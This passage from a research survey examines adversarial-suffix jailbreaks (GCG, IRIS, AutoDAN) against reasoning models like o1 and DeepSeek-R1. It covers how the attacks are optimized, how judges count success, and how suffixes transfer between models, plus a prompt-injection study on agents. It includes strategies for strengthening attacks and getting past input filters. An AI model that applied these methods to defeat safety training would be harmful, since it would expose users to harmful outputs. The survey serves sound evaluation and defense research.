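$$p(y \mid q, s) \;\ge\; p(r_0 \mid q, s)\; p(y \mid q, s, r_0).$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the probability of success, but the bound is weak for a long trace. Even if every token of a 1,000-token trace had a probability of 99%, the model would write that exact trace only about once in 23,000 runs. A suffix can succeed without producing that trace, since many differently worded traces could lead to the same answer. The search therefore optimizes for exact wording that doesn't matter. Zaremba and colleagues used a related objective with sampled traces, but they optimized soft tokens, which are arbitrary input vectors and much easier to adjust than real tokens.

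Averaging over new traces comes closest to what the attacker actually wants. A standard technique from reinforcement learning, REINFORCE, also gets around the missing part of the gradient. If *c* is the judge's score, then for a reasoning model

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[c] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, c\; \nabla \log p(r, y \mid q, s) \,\big].$$

Here *y* is the full answer, and the average is over traces and answers sampled from the model. The right-hand side needs only the gradient of the probability of text already sampled, which software can compute. In effect, the search makes high-scoring samples more likely.

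Geisler and colleagues combined this technique with GCG on ordinary chatbots. At each step, they generated a few replies and used them to score all 512 candidates, much like the renewed trace in the table. On 200 HarmBench requests, the attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B rose from 35% to 73%. But they limited replies to 128 tokens during the search, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works through a trace of 1,000 tokens or more.

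Adding one random reply to the usual target string brought almost no improvement, which was an early sign of how much noise matters. The team left the random reply out when choosing between candidates, partly because a single sample made the choice unstable. They supplied a ready-made harmful opening because a safety-trained model rarely produces a harmful reply by chance at the start of a search.

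The noise would be severe for an attacker who only counts harmful answers. Suppose all 512 candidates have a true success rate of 2% and the attacker tests each on ten traces. By luck alone, about eight of them will appear to succeed at least 20% of the time, and the search will choose one of those. Later in the search, telling a 31% success rate from a 33% one would take over 1,000 traces per candidate just to bring the standard error of the difference down to two percentage points. Scoring the probability of a target opening after each trace would reduce the noise but bring back some of the problems of a fixed target.

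### How the two factors combine

Suppose a suffix corrupts the trace 60% of the time, meaning that the model starts reasoning about how to comply. After a corrupted trace, the answer is harmful 50% of the time, and after an intact trace, 2% of the time. The total success rate is

$$0.60 \times 0.50 + 0.40 \times 0.02 = 0.308,$$

or about 31%. Nearly all of it comes from corrupted traces.

A search aimed at the start of the trace mainly changes the share of traces that are corrupted, which is 60% here. Even if that share rose to 100%, the attack would succeed only half the time. A second model might be just as easy to steer at the start but recover much more often, so that only 5% of corrupted traces lead to a harmful answer. The attack would then succeed 3.8% of the time, although the loss at the start of the trace could be the same for both models.

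Optimization may have a similar limitation on ordinary chatbots. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG mostly made Llama 3.1 8B refuse less often, while the replies that weren't refusals became little or no more harmful. They expected this from GCG's usual objective, which rewards agreement. But they couldn't explain why they saw nearly the same pattern with Geisler and colleagues' objective, which rewards harmful content directly.

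A 31% success rate is also more useful to an attacker who can try again. If the runs are independent, at least one of five will succeed about 84% of the time. In Beyer and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded on 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B when they sampled one reply, and on 79% when they sampled 50 and counted any success. An experiment that samples only one reply per request can therefore miss a suffix that works fairly often.

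### Telling robustness from a failed search

A low attack success rate on a reasoning model may reflect a weak search rather than a robust model, as it may for plain GCG on Llama-3. The same ambiguity arose years earlier in research on image classifiers.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them seemed strong mainly because they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient. The team broke six of these completely and one partially. They named the problem obfuscated gradients and described three causes:

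- Some defenses include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding.
- Others add randomness, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next.
- Still others run a network many times in a row, feeding each output back in, until the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

A reasoning trace has all three features because the software picks discrete tokens, usually at random, and runs the network once for each token. Reasoning could therefore obstruct attackers, even though no one designed it to.

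One of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke resized and padded each image at random. They averaged the gradient over random samples, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The defense's developers had called an attack that covered many random choices "computationally impossible" and suggested that it might not converge. The equivalent attack on a reasoning model averages over traces, but tokens are harder to optimize than pixels, and a trace can vary in many more ways than the size and position of an image.

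The comparison with image defenses is also limited because resizing an image adds no information about what it shows, whereas a trace can include a real check of whether the request is harmful. Two of the nine image defenses held up. Both had trained the classifier on attacked images, so the low success of attacks against them reflected at least some real robustness. A trace could help a reasoning model both by letting it check the request and by making the attacker's search harder.

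Athalye and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the search shouldn't count as robustness, so a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the same standard to language models and say that a defense offers no true computational security if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. By that standard, the 12 GPU-hours estimated above wouldn't protect a model. The computation required can still deter someone who has easier ways to get the same information, but this depends on the attacker's options and may change as hardware improves.

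Nasr and colleagues also show that a weak attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. They tested 12 defenses for language models, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team thinks gradient-based attacks on language models are still unreliable and generally recommends other methods.

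Changing the objective is sometimes enough to raise the attack's success rate. Geisler and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-3-8B defended by circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful content. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with the usual target string and 23% with the new objective, using the same number of steps. The rate was 50% on a subset of requests where an attack on the undefended model had already produced a harmful reply to use as a starting point.

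For a reasoning model, the simplest check is whether the search made the target string likely at the start of the trace. If the string is still unlikely after 500 steps, the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the model can recover. If the string has become likely and the answers are still safe, the model is recovering, at least from that opening.

Researchers with access to the weights can also skip the search and estimate the second factor in the sum directly by prefilling the trace with a corrupted opening. If the model still answers safely across many such openings, that would be good evidence that reasoning protects it. If it gives harmful answers, it is vulnerable once the trace has gone wrong, but there might be no suffix that makes it write such a trace.

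Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of a failing search, most of which also apply to suffixes. An attack with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it. One image defense had a reported accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack, but images made to fool a different model reduced this to 67%, and Athalye and colleagues' own attack reduced it to 30%. If a suffix from another model works better than one optimized on the reasoning model itself, the optimization is probably at fault. The same is true if random suffixes succeed where gradient-based search fails, or if more steps and longer suffixes bring no improvement.

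An unrestricted attack should succeed nearly every time. Zaremba and colleagues' unrestricted soft tokens came close on o1-series models, which suggests that their optimization was working. If even soft tokens fail, the objective or the code may be faulty.

The most informative experiment would average over sampled traces and raise the budget in stages, with more steps and more traces per candidate. It would also run the same attack on a closely matched model that answers without reasoning. If the success rate levels off low on the reasoning model but keeps rising on the other, the trace probably protects the model. If it keeps rising with the budget on the reasoning model, earlier attacks failed mostly because they used too little compute. Even a low plateau wouldn't prove that the model is safe, because that would require ruling out every possible attack.

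## How attack success is counted when a model reasons first

The same attack on the same model can have very different success rates depending on how researchers count successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on Qwen3-8B, which can reason before it answers, using 50 AdvBench requests. The success rate was 74% when measured by a check for refusal phrases, 24% by a trained classifier, and 28% by a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

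### The judge

The phrase check counts a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal wording, such as an apology. Tan and colleagues compared this check with GPT-4o's judgments of whether each response was harmful. They attacked two small chatbots with GCG and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Model | Requests | Phrase check | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
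| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |

The phrase check gives higher rates because a response can avoid refusing without helping. Another of Nguyen and colleagues' tests translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and 31 of 50 responses from Vicuna only translated the request back into English. The phrase check gave this attack an average success rate of 96.0% across three models, while the language-model judge gave it 2.7%.

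The choice of judge can also determine whether a new method looks like an improvement. Tan and colleagues tried a version of GCG that chooses replacements partly at random. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate measured by the phrase check from 68.7% to 73.6%, but the rate judged by GPT-4o stayed about the same.

Reasoning makes the phrase check even less reliable. In its trace, a model can restate the request, recall a safety rule and conclude that it should decline without using any of the listed phrases. If the output ends before the final answer, the check records a success. The check can also count a successful attack as a failure when the trace includes a draft refusal but the model goes on to comply. On gpt-oss-20b, Tan and colleagues found that the check failed almost completely because the model rarely used explicit refusal phrases in its "thinking responses". They used only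 GPT-4o to judge attacks on that model.

Other judges do better on reasoning models, but none is fully reliable. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four automatic judges with hand-labeled responses from six reasoning models. The phrase check was right 70.2% of the time, the HarmBench classifier 80.9% and Meta's Llama Guard 88.2%. These figures may somewhat overstate the judges' accuracy, since the team dropped 88 of the 360 responses as too ambiguous to label.

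Llama Guard's lead may also not hold for responses to an attack. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight judges on jailbreak responses and found that Llama Guard was among those that missed successful attacks. Huang and colleagues, who used Llama Guard 2 for most of their tests, report that language-model judges missed harmful responses two to three times as often with IRIS as with other attacks. One reason is that IRIS suffixes sometimes make the model answer in a foreign language.

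A judge that makes mistakes can still support a fair comparison if it makes them equally often on both models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when it doesn't. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The expected result is

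$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The reported success rates are then 46% and 60%, though the models are equally safe. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary chatbot carries this risk because their responses differ in length and style. Chouldechova and colleagues add that gibberish suffixes may confuse a model into producing responses that judges wrongly count as harmful.

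### The trace, the answer or both

Researchers also have to decide which part of the response to grade. Jiang and colleagues had Llama Guard grade the trace and the answer separately for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions. They used plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT and jailbreak prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, with no optimized suffixes. Their results give four different rates for the same responses:

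| Response counts as unsafe if | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is unsafe | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| The trace is unsafe | 57.2% | 44.6% |
| Either is unsafe | 58.9% | 51.1% |
| Both are unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongREJECT, more than a fifth of the responses had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues likewise found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that R1 models' traces were less safe than their answers on most benchmarks they tested.

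Studies differ in whether they grade the model's reasoning trace or only its final answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) grades only the final answer, while *HarmThoughts* (2026) gives every sentence of the trace one of 16 labels. Grading the trace makes sense if users can read it, and some work on longer reasoning measures robustness this way. Outsiders can't grade the traces of o1 or o3-mini, so Jiang and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their study. A fair comparison between those models and DeepSeek-R1 has to grade only the final answers.

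Sometimes a response has no answer to grade because the model never closes its reasoning trace. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) uses the term overflow for a response that reaches its token limit, 32,000 in that study, before the model produces the end-of-thinking marker. A model can also stop early without closing its trace. A higher token limit would help with overflow but not with early stopping. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found both problems in one fine-tuned model, which left the trace unclosed in 41.8% of its responses to chemistry questions, nearly always because of overflow, and in 55.1% of its responses to math problems, almost always because it stopped early.

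As an invented example, suppose someone asks a model how to break into a neighbor's house. The reasoning trace first lists tools and steps, then identifies the request as help with burglary and concludes that it should be refused. The answer after the end-of-thinking marker is a one-sentence refusal. If the token limit had cut off the response just after the list of steps, the output would contain the steps but no refusal.

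| Judge and what it reads | Complete response | Response cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase check, whole output | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
| Harm judge, answer only | Attack failed | Nothing to grade |
| Harm judge, trace only | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| Harm judge, answer if there is one, otherwise whole output | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* uses the rule in the last row. This rule lets the same procedure grade models with and without a trace, and it catches attacks that disrupt the format. The choice of rule matters a good deal in this paper because only 68.65% of the main model's outputs under GCG contained the marker. Developers could instead force the marker after a fixed amount of reasoning. According to the paper, this might make the model safer, but its evaluation doesn't assume that a developer would do it.

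Suppose that 30 of 100 responses never close the reasoning trace and that 7 of the other 70 have harmful answers. The success rate is 7% if researchers count the unclosed responses as failed attacks and 10% if they exclude them. If they grade the unclosed traces and find them all harmful, the rate is 37%.

### How many tries count

Huang and colleagues define success rates for three ways an attacker can use several suffixes. Suppose there are *N* requests and *N* suffixes, with suffix *s<sub>i</sub>* optimized for request *q<sub>i</sub>*. Let *J*(*q<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>j</sub>*) be 1 if suffix *s<sub>j</sub>* works on request *q<sub>i</sub>* and 0 if it doesn't.

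The per-request rate tests each suffix only on its own request:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{request}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(q_i, s_i).$$

The universal rate takes the single suffix that works on the most requests:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{universal}} = \max_{j}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(q_i, s_j).$$

The best-of-*N* rate counts a request as broken if any of the suffixes works on it:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best-of-}N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; J(q_i, s_j).$$

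Here is an invented set of results for three requests and three suffixes:

| | Suffix 1 | Suffix 2 | Suffix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Request 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Request 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only suffix 2 works on its own request, so the per-request rate is 1/3, or 33%. Suffix 2 also works on request 1, which makes the universal rate 2/3, or 67%. Every request has at least one suffix that works, so the best-of-3 rate is 100%. A suffix picked at random would succeed 4/9 of the time, or 44%.

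To avoid inflating the universal rate in their tests on commercial models, Huang and colleagues chose the suffix using 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. Best-of-*N* required 2,500 responses instead of 50, so they calculated it for only some of the models.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counts 2% of harmless responses as successes and its errors are independent, 50 harmless responses to one request will include at least one false success about 64% of the time. More tries can also change which judge reports the higher success rate. In Huang and colleagues' HarmBench results for o1-mini, the success rate with a single suffix was 36% according to Llama Guard 2 and 43% according to the HarmBench classifier. With the best of 50 suffixes, the rates were 86% and 71%.

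Repeated tries can succeed without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% by all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% by the phrase check, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language-model judge. An informal manual reading suggested a rate of about 42%.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method scored 89%. The rival method took the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG had only one. In their own test, they sampled 50 responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat to each unmodified request, with a high setting for randomness, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A best-of-*N* attack should therefore be compared with unmodified requests that get the same number of tries, and running one suffix several times counts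 as several tries.

### Search budgets, request sets and filters

The amount of searching behind a suffix varies just as widely. Nguyen and colleagues used 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 128,000 in total, half as many as in Zou and colleagues' original set-up. Tan and colleagues used 200 steps with 100 candidates per step, or 20,000 in total, to keep the computation feasible. Ciosek and colleagues ran only 25 steps. A low success rate after a shorter search is weaker evidence that a model is robust.

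The choice of requests also affects success rates. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's were higher for coding requests. Some collections include requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, which had reported success rates of 31% to 52% with no attack. One was a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the political category clearly violated OpenAI's policy. Other collections are too easy to be a useful test of safety. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* uses only harder benchmarks for its success rates because its models were already almost as safe as they could be on standard ones.

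With commercial models, a separate filter may block a prompt before the model sees it. When Huang and colleagues sent 2,500 IRIS prompts to o1-mini through OpenAI's developer interface, the filter blocked 1,023, the model refused 939, and 538 succeeded. The success rate is 21.5% of all prompts, or 36.4% of those that reached the model. The first rate describes the service an attacker faces, and the second is a better guide to whether the model's reasoning protects it. Even the second rate is not a clean measure of the model alone, since the prompts that passed the filter may differ from those it blocked.

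### Why a random suffix is a needed control

A suffix of random tokens can change a response without any optimization. It makes the input unusual, which could weaken a refusal or garble the answer in a way that misleads the judge. On a reasoning model, it could also prevent the reasoning trace from closing. Researchers need to know how often random suffixes have these effects before they can attribute a success to the search.

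Ciosek and colleagues ran this control by drawing every suffix token at random from the model's vocabulary. They used one suffix per request and did not score candidates. On Llama-2-7B, random suffixes did nearly half as well as GCG suffixes on HarmBench, so random text alone could account for much of GCG's success there. On a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, the success rates were 6.0% for random suffixes and 21.0% for GCG. For Qwen2.5-3B, they were 1.0% and 60.0%, so the search almost certainly mattered.

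Optimized suffixes should be compared with random suffixes of the same length, using the same judge, token limit and number of tries. If an attack uses the best of 50 optimized suffixes, the control should use the best of 50 random ones. This matters especially when the attack's success rate is low, as it was for Tan and colleagues on gpt-oss-20b. Their baseline was the request with no suffix, which almost never succeeded. That suggests the suffixes had some effect, but random tokens might have had a similar one.

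## Suffixes transferred from other models to o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1

Huang and colleagues showed in early 2025 that strings made on Llama-3-8B, a small open chatbot that doesn't reason before it answers, can jailbreak several reasoning models without further search. But the high success rates come from readable text. The gibberish from plain GCG failed completely on o3-mini, the only reasoning model for which they report GCG results.

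### The transfer experiment

The team ran a separate search on Llama-3-8B for each of 50 AdvBench requests, producing 50 suffixes. The search used the IRIS objective, which adds a penalty on the refusal direction to the usual target string. They sent the best suffix to commercial models with 50 new AdvBench requests, and also calculated best-of-50 rates, where a request counts as broken if any of the suffixes works on it. Llama Guard 2 judged the responses.

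The researchers ran no search on any of the commercial models, but they may have used the target model to choose the best suffix. The paper defines the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target models, which would require trial queries to the target. However, it also describes an attacker who queries the target only once per request.

| Model | Reasons first | AdvBench, one suffix | AdvBench, best of 50 | HarmBench, one suffix | HarmBench, best of 50 |
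|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Yes | 48% | 82% | – | – |
| o1-mini | Yes | 54% | 88% | 43% | 71% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 66% | 78% | – | – |
| deepseek-reasoner | Yes | 90% | 100% | – | – |
| deepseek-chat | No | 80% | 98% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | No | 52% | – | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | No | 76% | 86% | 56% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 86% | 90% | 73% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 90% | 96% | 88% | 100% |

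The two DeepSeek names are the ones the company's API used at the time for R1 and its ordinary chat model, V3. With only 50 AdvBench requests, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The HarmBench columns are a harder test because none of the suffixes came from HarmBench requests. These columns also use a different judge, the HarmBench classifier. When Llama Guard 2 judged both sets, the single suffix's success rate fell from 54% on AdvBench to 36% on HarmBench for o1-mini, and from 76% to 44% for GPT-4o, so the AdvBench figures probably overstate how well the suffix would work on unfamiliar requests.

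Huang and colleagues don't report how often these models answered the same requests without a suffix. This matters most for R1 because, in Jiang and colleagues' tests, R1 and its distilled versions gave unsafe answers to many plain requests. Some of the 90% may therefore be requests that R1 would have answered without a suffix.

### Readable text and gibberish

All the figures in the table come from combining IRIS with AutoDAN, a 2023 attack that doesn't use GCG's token-by-token search. AutoDAN starts from a human-written jailbreak prompt. A genetic algorithm varies the text, keeps the versions that score best on the objective, and recombines them. The resulting prompt still reads as ordinary language, and Huang and colleagues describe the method as only partially automatic for this reason. The prompt is closer to a polished role-play prompt than to the suffixes that Zou and colleagues introduced.

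The team compared four methods by their best-of-50 success on AdvBench. One, SCAV, also builds on AutoDAN but guides it with a classifier trained on the source model's internal activations.

| Method | o3-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Plain AutoDAN | 38% | 70% | 96% |
| SCAV | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 78% | 86% | 96% |

A single suffix succeeded on 28% of requests to o3-mini when optimized with plain AutoDAN, and on 66% when the team added IRIS. The refusal-direction penalty in IRIS, calculated only on Llama-3, therefore seems to help against a reasoning model from a different company. It's less clear how much of the 28% comes from AutoDAN's search, since the paper doesn't report a score for the handwritten starting text alone.

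Plain GCG's results don't show that reasoning protected o3-mini. Its 50 different suffixes broke no requests on o3-mini, and the same suffixes broke only one of 50 on GPT-4o, which doesn't reason.

The suffixes were also weak to begin with, since plain GCG almost never works on Llama-3, their source model. In *AnchorRep* (2026), which studies a defense against transferred attacks, a similar GCG search succeeded 5% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 77% on Mistral. A suffix that rarely works on its source model is a poor test of other models, although these suffixes did succeed 70% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

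A filter could produce the same result, because gibberish is easy to detect. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of DSN, a gradient-based attack similar to GCG, from 93% to 1%. A handwritten instruction that forbids the usual refusal wording succeeded 94% of the time with or without the filter. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o3-mini's developer interface had such a filter, or whether OpenAI had trained its models on published GCG suffixes.

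Gibberish can affect o3-mini in other ways, since suffixes that prolong reasoning transferred to it in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025). A fairer test of whether gibberish can also break o3-mini's refusals would combine GCG with IRIS. This combination raised the success of a single gibberish suffix from 2% to 22% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 30% on GPT-4. Huang and colleagues don't report results for the combination on any reasoning model, so their work doesn't show whether strong gibberish transfers to one.

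### The input filter on o1

OpenAI had a filter on its o1 models that returned an error code instead of a response. It blocked about two-fifths of all the IRIS prompts to o1-mini, but only two of the 50 AdvBench prompts with the single best suffix. o1-mini answered 27 of the other 48 and refused 21, so the model's own refusals account for nearly all the failures. Leaving out the two blocked prompts would raise the success rate only from 54% to 56%. If the team chose the best suffix by its results on o1-mini, it may have ranked first partly because it got past the filter so often.

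A filter that blocks two-fifths of the prompts is only a modest obstacle to an attacker with 50 suffixes, who needs just one success per request. The filter could still matter if OpenAI uses the blocked prompts to identify and suspend accounts, which this experiment didn't test.

### OpenAI's claims for o1

When OpenAI introduced o1, it said the model's reasoning made it safer and reported a StrongREJECT score for o1-preview far above GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues tested reasoning models partly because outside researchers had done little to check such claims. They concluded that better reasoning had little effect on resistance to jailbreaks.

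Their single-suffix results are more favorable to OpenAI than that conclusion. The suffix worked on 24 of 50 requests to o1-preview and 38 of 50 to GPT-4o, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The success rates for o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini were 54% and 86%, a similar gap. With 50 suffixes to try, however, the rates were 82% for o1-preview and 86% for GPT-4o, and 88% for o1-mini and 90% for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted more of the attempts, but on AdvBench this barely reduced the number of requests that a persistent attacker could get answered.

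The difference between single attempts may not come from reasoning either. A model could benefit from being taught safety rules, as o1 was, even if it doesn't write a long reasoning trace. The single suffix succeeded on 52% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4, which doesn't reason, about the same as for the two o1 models. On HarmBench, it succeeded on only 26% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 43% for o1-mini.

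OpenAI's figures and those of Huang and colleagues can both be accurate, because StrongREJECT uses other jailbreaks and grades responses on a different scale. IRIS was also new when Huang's team tested it, so OpenAI probably hadn't trained its models to resist it.

### The dispute over transfer

Researchers already disagreed about transfer between ordinary chatbots. Zou and colleagues had presented transfer as a general property of GCG suffixes. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this claim on 13 open models. "Universal" in the title means working across models, not across requests.

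They rebuilt three combinations of source models from the 2023 paper, based on Vicuna and Guanaco, and made three suffixes with each. They measured a suffix's effect by subtracting the success rate of plain requests from the success rate with the suffix. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but on average the suffixes did not raise the success rate on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B or one version of Starling-7B, even though the test used the same 25 requests as the search.

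Meade and colleagues think safety training explains the difference. Llama-2, Gemma and Starling learned from human or AI preferences between responses, while models such as Vicuna only imitated example replies. Optimizing the suffixes on preference-trained models didn't improve transfer either. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. The team reproduced transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little on GPT-4. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes can't exist.

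The high success rates that Huang and colleagues report conflict less with this finding than they seem to, because they come from the best of many suffixes. Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of suffixes transfer well. If the true share is 8%, a set of three suffixes has a 78% chance of containing none that transfer well, while a set of 50 has a 98% chance of containing at least one. Meade and colleagues averaged over three suffixes, so they would usually see little transfer even if a few suffixes did transfer well.

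Choosing the best suffix made a large difference on some models. GCG suffixes from Llama-3 succeeded 12% of the time on one version of Mistral when each was tried on its own request, while the best of them succeeded on 84% of requests. But on Llama-2 and Llama-3, the best GCG suffix from any other model worked on at most 4% of requests, which agrees with Meade and colleagues' finding about preference-trained models.

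Later studies also found uneven transfer. In *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), which also placed the optimized tokens before the request, strings from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model succeeded up to 60% of the time on Vicuna, but only 1% on Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from the better-defended Llama 3.2 worked more often on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. This would make Llama-3 a sensible source for an attack if the search can find a suffix that works on it.

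The dispute implies that GCG suffixes normally fail to transfer to any model with thorough safety training, including reasoning models. Readable strings worked on o1 and R1, but this doesn't contradict Meade and colleagues, who tested only GCG.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences other than reasoning. The closest pair in Huang and colleagues' experiment is deepseek-reasoner (R1) and deepseek-chat (V3). DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, and they share an architecture with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The single suffix worked on 90% of requests to R1 and 80% of requests to V3. The difference is only five requests and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that reasoning protected R1.

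R1 and V3 share a base model but then went through different training, including different safety training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The paper also doesn't specify whether the judge read R1's trace. If it did, harmful text in the trace could have raised R1's score but not V3's, since V3 has no trace. Both rates are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference to show. A weaker attack might separate the two models better.

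*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) did find a large difference. The study compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts using garak, an open-source tool that sends a model a fixed collection of known attacks. One of the 35 tests used adversarial suffixes.

| Family | Ordinary model | Success | Reasoning model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 0% | R1 | 47.4% |
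| Qwen | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | QwQ-32B | 42.3% |
| Llama | Llama-3.3-70B | 23.1% | Nemotron Super 49B | 0% |

In two of the three families, the suffixes worked only on the reasoning model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that R1 and QwQ treat everything in the prompt as meaningful, including a strange suffix that a non-reasoning model would ignore. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit Nemotron, which is also a reasoning model. They attribute Nemotron's result to better handling of malicious suffixes.

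A single test this small is weak evidence. Krishna and colleagues sampled each prompt three times, and their percentages are consistent with 26 prompts per model. They don't identify the suffixes or explain how the tool scored success in this test. If it searched for refusal phrases, it could have misclassified responses from R1 and QwQ, as the same kind of check did with gpt-oss in Tan and colleagues' tests.

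The Qwen and Llama pairs are also less closely matched than the DeepSeek pair. Qwen2.5-Coder is a programming model. NVIDIA made Nemotron, which has 21 billion fewer parameters than Meta's Llama-3.3 and was trained differently. The paper dates its QwQ-32B to November 2024, when only a preview version was available, so it may not be the model Alibaba released in March 2025.

The other tests in the paper show no general effect of reasoning. An attack in which one language model rewrites jailbreaks for another succeeded 81.5% of the time on R1 and 3.7% on V3, but R1 was much less willing than V3 to write malicious code. Averaged over all 35 tests, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the ordinary ones. Nearly half of those tests were versions of the same role-play jailbreak, so the averages depend heavily on how the models handle role play.

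Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, provide a cleaner measurement using a different kind of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. They used GCG on Qwen3-4B to find gibberish to place before and after the hidden instruction, then reused the successful strings on larger models. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the instruction, such as sending an email, so the result didn't depend on a judge's reading of a response or trace.

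Strings made for one task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 24.4% on Qwen3-235B, and 21.7% on that model's Thinking version. For strings made to work on many tasks, the rates were 47.5%, 29.6% and 22.3%. Moving from the source model to a larger one in the same family lowered the success rate much more than adding reasoning did. Hofer and colleagues interpret the smaller drop with reasoning as a modest benefit, though it comes from only 20 combinations of tasks and could also reflect other training differences.

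The same strings succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 used reasoning, but the test included no non-reasoning model from OpenAI or Anthropic for comparison. As with plain GCG on o3-mini, the strings may have failed only because the models came from a different family. Also, prompt injection tests whether a model obeys instructions from the wrong source, and a model that resists it well could still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

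### Models released in 2026

A non-exhaustive search found no published transfer tests on 2026 models with reasoning turned on. The closest results come from Luo and Han, who tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off to study the models' basic safety behavior. They allowed 15 attempts at each of 200 HarmBench requests and used strings that other researchers' methods had produced on older models.

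| Attack | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| DSN, optimized suffix alone | 2% | 28.5% |
| Handwritten template with an optimized suffix | 74% | 96% |

The attack that included readable text again did far better than gibberish alone, this time on models with no reasoning trace. Luo and Han didn't test the template without its suffix, so the suffix may have contributed little. A newer model isn't necessarily harder to break with an old string. The template attack had succeeded on only 9% of requests to the older GPT-4o, although that test used a different set of requests.

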